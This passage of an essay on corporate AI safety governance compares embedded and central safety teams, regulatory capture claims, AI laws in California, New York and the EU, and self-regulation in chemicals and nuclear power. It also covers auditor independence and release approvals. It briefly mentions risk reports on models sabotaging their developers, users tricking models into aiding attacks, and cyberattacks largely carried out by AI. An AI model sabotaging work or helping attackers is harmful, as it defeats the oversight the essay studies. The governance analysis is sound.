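Companies that break up a safety team often say that its members will be more effective working alongside product developers. A good argument for this is that staff who sit with developers hear about new plans while they are still easy to change, which avoids the late reviews that ethics staff complained about in interviews.

The drawback is that the embedded specialists may answer to a manager who also has to deliver the product. They can also lose sight of dangers that build up across several areas. Suppose that three specialists each estimate a 3 per cent chance that a model will cause a disaster in their own field, and that the company releases models only if the risk is below 5 per cent. Each specialist would approve the model. But if the three dangers are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

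1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

Somebody has to combine the estimates. At OpenAI the specialists report to Jain, who could do this, so the new arrangement does not have to fail in this way. But she would need enough staff to question the estimates as well as add them up.

Microsoft did the opposite of what OpenAI describes. It kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and closed the ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply those rules to their products. If integration makes safety work effective, that was the wrong choice. Former members of the closed team told Platformer that product staff often did not know how to apply the central office's principles without help.

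Meta has moved furthest towards letting product teams judge their own risks. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new or complicated problems. Automation would reduce the delays that false alarms cause, but it relies on product teams to recognise and report their own risks.

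The cases do not show that either a separate safety team or safety staff spread among other groups is reliably better. Google's reviewers had their own team and still could not stop the launch of Bard. OpenAI restricted work on Astra about a week after it had reportedly spread its Preparedness staff among other groups, so the new arrangement did not prevent a serious finding from reaching its leaders. This is useful evidence that the reorganisation had not ended OpenAI's ability to detect dangers, but much weaker evidence that it helped, because the staff, tests and framework all predated it and the attack on Hugging Face had already put management on alert.

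It makes more sense to keep some safety work close to development and make some of it independent than to use one arrangement for all of it. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests needs to work closely with the other developers. The person who judges whether that training worked should not depend on them for a promotion. Boeing's experience supports this division, since its delegated engineers understood the aircraft well but their managers could punish them for objecting. NASA took separation too far, and safety staff who could not do their own analyses had little basis for challenging the shuttle programme.

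Companies could use their own records to test the case for integration. If it is right, product teams should make more safety changes early in development after a reorganisation, and at least as many serious objections should reach senior management as before. Fewer objections could mean that developers are fixing problems sooner or that specialists have stopped raising them. An outside group could tell which by running the same tests on models from before and after the reorganisation.

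## Do internal teams replace outside regulation or help it work?

An outside group can rerun an AI company's safety tests only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Until 2025, the company almost always decided. Europe and California have since turned parts of companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. As a result, internal safety teams now produce much of the evidence that regulators rely on, as well as advising managers.

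Critics suspect regulatory capture, but they disagree about whether AI companies want stricter or weaker rules. Some say the companies exaggerate dangers to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others say the companies show off their safety teams to avoid strict rules. The opposing view is that no regulator could oversee AI without competent people inside the companies.

### How company staff influence the rules

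In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it harms the public interest, as Carpenter and Moss do. To find out how AI companies exert influence in the United States, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and campaign groups. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees identified agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

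Safety teams can contribute to several of these channels, even if nobody on the team intends it. The most obvious is expertise, because officials who know little about AI ask the people who know most, and those people mostly work for the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may depend on advisers with a stake in the result. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared arguing with a company about technical details to arguing with an army about its own statistics. Companies also decide what to disclose. OpenAI, for example, published less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models.

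People also move between companies and government. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. But governments also need to recruit from industry. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, had previously led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. The interviewees disagreed about how much this movement mattered in 2024, though some expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret.

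A company's policies can become the starting point for a law. Several experts worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (an early safety framework) and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 would set the agenda for regulation. Officials who begin with a company's document may never consider measures the company left out, such as licensing or strict liability for harm.

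Companies can use their safety work to argue against binding rules. One interviewee said companies selectively shared examples of responsible behaviour to suggest that government had less need to intervene. Yew and Judge develop this criticism in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that safety tests and alignment techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

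Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those experts said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. Opinion may have hardened since then. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

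The interview counts are a guide to what informed people worried about, but they don't measure how often the influence worked. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer may have prompted some answers by showing people a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. The United States also had hardly any AI law to capture in early 2024.

### Do safety rules protect large companies from small ones?

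David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation of capture on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 the month before.

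Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director and an early backer of OpenAI, also defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

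Sacks's theory is respectable and consistent with Stigler's. Complying with a law has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If SB 53 cost every large developer $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent. A fast-growing developer that had just crossed the law's revenue threshold would have reason to object.

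The law fits the accusation badly, however. Most startups have never trained a model large enough for the law to cover, and those that have face lighter duties until they reach the revenue threshold, while Anthropic has to comply in full. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would more plausibly have asked for a licence that every developer needed before training a model. Anthropic may still gain from the law, since it already had most of the required procedures while some rivals did not. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a large company can favour a law that turns its existing practice into a minimum for everyone else. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still have to show that the public lost out.

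Wei and colleagues note that companies and investors sometimes allege capture to resist rules they dislike, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped to justify deregulating the ride-for-hire trade.

### Can a safety team make a law less likely?

The opposite charge, that voluntary frameworks can take the place of regulation, is harder to dismiss. A voluntary framework lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. If legislators had decided against a law because of that promise, the public would have had neither the promise nor the law.

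Whether this possibility outweighs the good a safety team does depends on how effective the team is. Suppose that a law would reduce a company's risk of causing a disaster by 50 per cent, and that legislators are 60 per cent likely to pass it. With no safety team, the expected reduction is

0.6 × 50% = 30%

Now suppose that the company sets up a team that reduces the risk by 10 per cent, but that its existence reassures legislators and halves the chance of the law. If the law does pass, the team removes a tenth of the remaining risk, for a total reduction of 55 per cent. The expected reduction is then

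0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 10% = 23.5%

The public is worse off even though the team does useful work. If the team reduced the risk by 30 per cent and had the same effect on legislators, the expected reduction would rise to 40.5 per cent. The team would have to reduce the risk by about 18 per cent for the public to break even. The calculation favours the company because it leaves out careless competitors, which a law would also bind but the company's safety team does not affect.

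Nobody knows the real figures, and a safety team might make a law more likely. The team's staff can publish evidence of danger, show that a safeguard is affordable, or tell legislators that voluntary measures are failing. A legislature can also require a test with more confidence if some companies already run it.

Those who defend internal teams add that a law needs competent people to carry it out. An official can order a company to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, but the report will be worthless if the company employs nobody who can run a demanding test. Insiders can also spot a danger sooner, as OpenAI's staff did with Astra.

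This is a good argument for having both kinds of oversight, but it gives regulators no reason to trust whatever a company's experts tell them. The FAA relied on Boeing employees to approve parts of the 737 MAX and did not hear about a test result that some of those employees knew about. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend paying for technical expertise in government and civil society, so that someone outside the companies can tell a serious test from a poor one.

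### What the law takes from company frameworks

By December 2026, two sets of binding rules were in force for the most advanced models. The EU AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of the act's voluntary code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027.

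| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Name who owns, supports, monitors and checks risk management, and give them enough staff and money | Describe in the published framework how the company makes sure it follows the framework | Much as in California |
| Assurance to the board | Internal or external assurance, given to the board or another independent body | No audit; directors and officers receive staff reports of danger at least quarterly | No comparable duty |
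| Protected reporting | Remind staff every year of the whistleblower policy; no retaliation | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous channel at large developers | Left to the state's general employment law |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

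All three build on the safety framework, which companies invented. SB 53 leaves companies the most control over the framework's content. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects the model from theft. The law sets no level of risk at which the company has to stop.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break a promise that is still in its framework, but the company chooses what to promise and can change those promises later. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its promise to pause without breaking this law, as long as it met that deadline. But managers can no longer quietly ignore the framework when a launch date approaches, and a safety team that objects can point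 to a legal duty instead of a company policy.

The European code goes further, requiring developers to consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The drafters did not simply copy the companies, since OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its own framework three months before the final code appeared in July 2025. The code also generally requires independent outside testers, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified testers. Developers must send the Commission a report on each model, so officials can question a safety team's conclusions before something goes wrong.

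European penalties are also much larger. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

SB 53 does more for individual members of a safety team. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. If a worker shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must show with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Someone who uses the anonymous channel receives monthly updates on the investigation. Their report also goes to the company's directors and officers, except anyone accused in it.

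SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps. An engineer on a product team who notices a danger may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law, and SB 53 does not protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper. Under SB 53, directors also learn what concerns employees reported, but they get no independent check on tests that raised no concerns.

The legislative history gives some reason to think the American laws were weaker because of the companies. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after much of the industry had opposed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreement on amendments that dropped the ban and cut the maximum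 fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The shift from SB 1047 to SB 53 is better evidence of capture than Anthropic's support for SB 53, because it moved the rules towards what many companies wanted. The evidence is still incomplete, because some academics and startup founders also opposed SB 1047, and an expert panel Newsom appointed after the veto recommended starting with transparency. He might have signed the same law on the panel's advice without any lobbying.

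The federal government has taken a less formal approach. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Within weeks, however, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

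Early access lets officials examine a model while the company can still change it. Neither American state law guarantees such access. But outsiders cannot see what officials test, or why they restrict one model and allow another. If a company's safety staff supplied the deciding evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the staff had informed the government honestly or steered its decision.

### Responsible Care and the missing iron fist

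The American chemical industry tried something similar to AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks long before those companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution and accidents, protecting workers and dealing with neighbours.

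The codes required companies to have procedures and specialists, but did not specify how much pollution to prevent. A company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, with no requirement for an outside check. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

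King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the yearly reports on toxic emissions that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

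Companies that joined the programme were already dirtier than others in the same branch. After 1990 they also improved more slowly, relative to their branch, than companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the study, so there was little data for this test. They found no evidence in any comparison that membership helped.

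After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and officials' attention to companies that had not joined. Members could then enjoy a better reputation without earning it, and critics see the same danger in a safety team created for show.

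Members might have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so membership did not stop companies from improving. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later used different methods to examine 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, and tried to correct for the kinds of company that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

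The same two economists found a different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, across 2,963 plants. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69 per cent.

This estimate is much less certain than it sounds. In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimate implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a simpler comparison of matched plants found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. There was no clear effect on fatal accidents.

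If the programme did prevent accidents but not pollution, the companies' own interests could explain why. An explosion destroys equipment and raises insurance costs, and managers can often make one less likely by being more attentive. Reducing pollution may require an expensive new process, and the benefit goes mainly to other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

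The trade association has since added some enforcement to Responsible Care. It introduced outside certification in 2005, and nearly 1,200 plants now undergo third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). It is not clear that this helped. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found in a preliminary analysis that certification reduced members' emissions compared with those of other plants, but a later version found no such reduction. An auditor may check that a company has the right procedures without checking whether they work.

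### How nuclear operators inspect one another

Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, watches the staff work and grades the plant. The chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A company with a badly run plant therefore faces both higher premiums and embarrassment.

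The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because nuclear companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants. This gave the best operators a reason to put pressure on the worst. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but when a failure harms a whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to others, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

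INPO also had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the nuclear industry's self-policing depended on the regulator's power to close a plant. Inspectors from the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the plant's management privately for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant, cutting off its revenue, after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that top management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left.

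Nuclear operations became much more reliable in these years. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in a year of operation, and by 2000 most reactors went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Nobody can say how much of this to credit to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

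Private and government oversight together did not prevent every failure. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Workers at the plant found the hole in March 2002, after both INPO and the NRC had missed it. The NRC had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspections but let the owner wait, and its inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company money had played a large part in that decision. A private inspectorate cannot rely on a regulator that puts the industry's finances first.

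INPO's conditions would be hard to reproduce in AI. In its early years most electricity companies had local monopolies and regulated prices, so they lost no customers by helping another operator. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and a developer that let rivals inspect its training methods could lose its lead. INPO also keeps its plant reports from the public, though the NRC can read them. If an AI version had no regulator behind it, the public would have to trust grades that nobody else could check.

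### When companies keep their promises to police themselves

Chemical and nuclear companies differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two industries to isolate the effect of regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, instead compared plants within one system, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Under an EPA policy, plants that found and reported their own violations could receive lower penalties if they also committed to policing themselves. Short and Toffel asked which plants went on to police themselves after making that commitment.

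Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The first two results are compatible because close inspection and an explicit threat affect companies differently. A company that expects inspectors to visit has a continuing reason to maintain its safeguards, and its safety staff can use the next visit to argue for a larger budget. If a company signs up only to escape a particular penalty, that incentive ends when the threat passes. Plants were not assigned to inspections at random, however, so companies that attracted close attention may also have differed in other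 ways.

Toffel and Short's earlier study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants which committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. Both effects were clear only among plants with clean records. Regulators apparently made a sensible distinction, which let them spend more time on worse plants. But if surveillance helps make companies keep their promises, a regulator who relaxes after seeing a promising safety programme could weaken that programme.

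An AI regulator might be tempted to reward companies with respected safety teams in the same way. But the EPA could at least base its decision on years of inspections and measured emissions. California's rules for AI developers have been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for about four months, so neither has much of a compliance record yet to show which companies deserve less oversight.

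## Which arrangements keep a safety team independent and competent?

A safety team must be able to find problems and free to report them. A company affects both through ordinary decisions about who the team answers to, what it may see and who can dismiss its head. Research on internal auditors suggests that a team with only the ability or only the freedom achieves little.

### Why skill and independence need each other

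Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*. They surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest American companies by revenue, about the 2009 financial year. They reasoned that an auditor must first detect an accounting error and then be willing to report it. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, and independence by how much influence the board's audit committee had over the audit team compared with senior management.

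Abbott and colleagues then looked for signs of unreliable accounts, such as abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, and an unusual difference can mean managers have adjusted the figures. The effects of the auditors' competence and independence depended on each other. The researchers concluded that internal auditors need both qualities to improve a company's financial reporting.

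This may explain why an earlier study, which added skill and independence into a single score, had mixed results. Suppose one team detects 90 per cent of errors but reports only 10 per cent of those it finds, while another detects half of errors and reports half of those. Each team's two rates average 50 per cent, but the first team reports 9 per cent of all errors and the second reports 25 per cent.

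The study compared companies at a single point in time, so well-run companies may have had both better auditors and better accounts. Hourly cost is also a rough measure of skill. But the study measured the quality of the accounts, which is closer to an outcome than the number of audits or reports.

A formal reporting line is a poor test of independence. In earlier research, 96 per cent of heads of internal audit agreed that they reported to the audit committee. If almost everyone has the same reporting line, it cannot explain why some auditors are more independent than others. Abbott and colleagues therefore asked who had influence in practice.

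### Reporting line, pay and dismissal

A safety team that reports to an executive has little protection when that executive wants to release a model. The board can protect it better, but cannot settle daily disputes about staff or computing power. In internal audit, companies often compromise by having the board choose the audit team's head and approve its plan, while the chief executive handles everyday administration.

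Control over pay and dismissal may matter more than formal reporting lines. Boeing reorganised its delegated engineers, but managers could still punish them through their salaries. If directors have the final say over the pay and dismissal of the head of safety, executives lose their easiest means of retaliation. But an incompetent head becomes harder to remove, and directors who rarely see the team's work may not recognise incompetence. A fixed term of several years, with early dismissal only for reasons given to the board in writing, would protect a head who criticises the company without making the job permanent.

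OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group much less protection. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI wants to combine experience with fresh perspectives, a reasonable aim for a group that judges fast-changing technology. But members who want another term have a reason not to become the company's most stubborn critics.

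Where staff expect to work next can also affect what they report. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for managers, and Abbott and colleagues warn that these auditors may hold back to please their future bosses. An AI company faces the same problem if it rotates engineers through its safety team. The engineers bring recent knowledge of how the models work but may not want to offend the department they will return to. The company could have them review only departments they neither came from nor plan to join.

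### The power to stop a release

A company can let its safety team advise, require its approval, or stop work automatically until the team has cleared it. Advice causes the least delay but is easy to ignore. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee can overrule the safety advisory group or decide without it. In OpenAI's words, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This lets leaders act quickly in an emergency, but they could also use it to release a model before the group has finished its review. The group's one small power is to decide whether OpenAI's safety framework covers a model when that is unclear.

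Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree that a risk assessment is good enough and that development or release can go ahead. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether safety work gets enough resources, and interprets the policy. The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

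Two approvals protect the public only if the two people think independently. Suppose each would wrongly approve 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block 10 per cent of safe ones. If their judgements are independent, both would approve a dangerous model only 9 per cent of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

However, 19 per cent of the safe models would be blocked by at least one of them. If the officer always follows the chief executive, the company releases 30 per cent of the dangerous models, as it would with no officer.

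Anthropic also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when one argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead: that the model is dangerous, but releasing it adds little risk because competitors have similar models. In other cases, they receive the report after the decision. The extra approval is well placed because any company in a race can find a competitor to cite. The trust is meant to represent Anthropic's public mission. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that it elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares.

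At Google DeepMind, committees of senior staff have a similar role. Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. Both were senior enough to get a plan carried out, but they were also part of the management that a safety team is supposed to check.

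| Body | Formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Assesses risks and safeguards, and recommends what to do | Leadership appoints it and can decide without it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board | Reviews decisions and demands information; the full board can reverse a decision | Has to learn of a problem in time |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves development and release decisions with the chief executive | No stated procedure for a disagreement |
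| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve reports that rely on comparisons with competitors; the trust can demand an outside review | Usually hear of a decision after the executives have made it |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025) | Review and approve responses to dangerous capabilities | Executives lead them |

An automatic stop, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts during training and testing, works best when a pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Pausing a public product after every unexplained alert would cut off customers with each false alarm, so a company would need much more reliable alerts to do this.

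### Access, money and a safe way to complain

Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of how safeguards should work. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and the company's own test results. Technical information includes code, logs and the models themselves.

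An auditor with only the first two kinds of access can establish what should happen, but not whether it does. Full technical access makes the check much stronger, but it gives more people the chance to leak or steal a model. A company can reduce this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, ending their access when the job finishes, or having them work in a controlled environment they can't copy from. A manager can also use security as an excuse to refuse access, so the board should hear about every refusal.

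The people who decide whether to release a model should not also control the safety team's budget. At OpenAI, the leaders who make the final release decision also provide the resources for its safety framework. Anthropic at least gives one named person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of overseeing whether the work has enough resources. A guaranteed share of computing power would be a stronger protection, but only if the company states what it is a share of and lets someone outside management measure it. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did not provide for outside measurement, and it was less generous than it sounded because of what the share was based on. A fixed share can also waste money in a quiet year, or fall short when a new model needs unusually thorough tests.

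Anthropic has the more detailed rules for staff who want to report a problem. They can report anonymously and choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a revised reporting policy that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach before they complain. This could help someone who is worried but unsure.

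Anonymity offers limited protection in a small team, where a manager may be able to guess who knew about a failed test. It also makes it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions. Companies can also show the evidence to more people. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, so more people could challenge a misleading claim, and anyone who does so anonymously is harder to identify. OpenAI lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Both practices increase the risk of leaks.

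### One company's audit plan

Gomez and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into three levels. A model audit examines whether tests reveal what a model can do and whether the model reliably refuses harmful requests. A system audit covers the safeguards around the model, such as protection against theft and monitoring of users. A governance audit checks whether the right people made a decision with the right information.

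Suppose a company's audit team has a permanent head, three other auditors and outside specialists who together do the work of one more person. If each of the five works 44 weeks a year, the team has 220 weeks of work to allocate. The board might approve the following plan, which uses Gomez and colleagues' options with hypothetical amounts of time.

| What the auditors check | Level | How often | Who does the work | What they need to see | Weeks of work a year |
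|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Model | Twice a year | Own auditors and outside testers | The model, its test records and code | 50 |
| Protection of the model against theft | System | Once a year | Own auditors only | Security systems and access records | 30 |
| Monitoring of how employees use unreleased models | System | Continuously | Software, with own auditors following up its alerts | Usage logs | 30 |
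| Release decisions | Governance | Once a year | Head of audit and outside specialists | Minutes, reports and interviews | 15 |
| Responses to staff complaints | Governance | Once a year | Head of audit | Complaint records and interviews | 10 |
| Two urgent reviews | Any | When a problem arises | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | 48 |

These tasks take 183 weeks. The remaining 37 are for planning and for checking whether managers have fixed the faults found in earlier audits.

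The company could save most of this effort by auditing only at the governance level, which would take 25 weeks and hardly disturb the engineers. But a governance audit can miss bad practice behind good procedures. Before the credit agency Equifax lost the personal data of well over 100 million people in 2017, it had a risk register and a policy for handling incidents, yet it left a known software flaw unrepaired. Model audits test the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, and their results go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new ways to trick models. They also can't show whether a thief could steal the model. System audits can, and ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills to do them. A system audit can establish whether the company would notice a user tricking the model into helping with an attack, but not how often such tricks succeed.

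**Frequency.** Companies in most industries audit their most serious risks about once a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models doubles roughly every six months, so it would grow about fourfold between yearly audits. The plan therefore has two model audits a year. Four would take another 50 weeks, bringing the total to 233, which is more than the team has. They would also take more of the safety researchers' time for interviews and document requests. Gomez and colleagues found few examples of such frequent audits even in other high-risk industries, and would keep them for the areas that change fastest or have just had a serious failure.

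The audit plan can also go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed an attack in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If a board had approved its audit plan that summer, its auditors might have been examining the wrong danger by then. The IIA requires internal auditors to reassess risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the assessment every quarter.

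This is why the plan holds back 48 weeks for urgent reviews. An urgent review takes about six to eight weeks and gives less certainty than a full audit. In the earlier example, the company had a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws and wanted to release it in six weeks. If a worrying test result prompted a review, the auditors would have to start immediately and might still delay the release by two weeks. They could save time by examining only the tests for cyberattacks.

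Permanent in-house auditors know the company and can work on its most sensitive systems without sending data elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt their findings because the company is auditing itself. A firm that provides the whole audit team may look more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the models and needs access to more secrets. It may also go easy on a client that buys its consulting services. The British bank Monzo began with outside auditors in 2018, later shared the work between them and its own staff, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. An AI company without audit experience could do the same.

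Gomez and colleagues think a shared team with a permanent head offers the best balance. The head can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and give outside specialists only what they need. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it makes the review depend on the quality of the answers. In the plan above, the company's own auditors could check those answers against the records.

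Sharing the work has a drawback that Gomez and colleagues do not emphasise. Abbott and colleagues say a large outside provider may threaten independence, because in-house auditors may fear that management will replace them with it. The company could avoid this by letting the board and the head of audit decide on outside help. It should also stop anyone from auditing a safeguard they recently helped to design. This matters a great deal in a field where the few people who understand a safeguard are often the people who built it.

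### Who checks the safety team?

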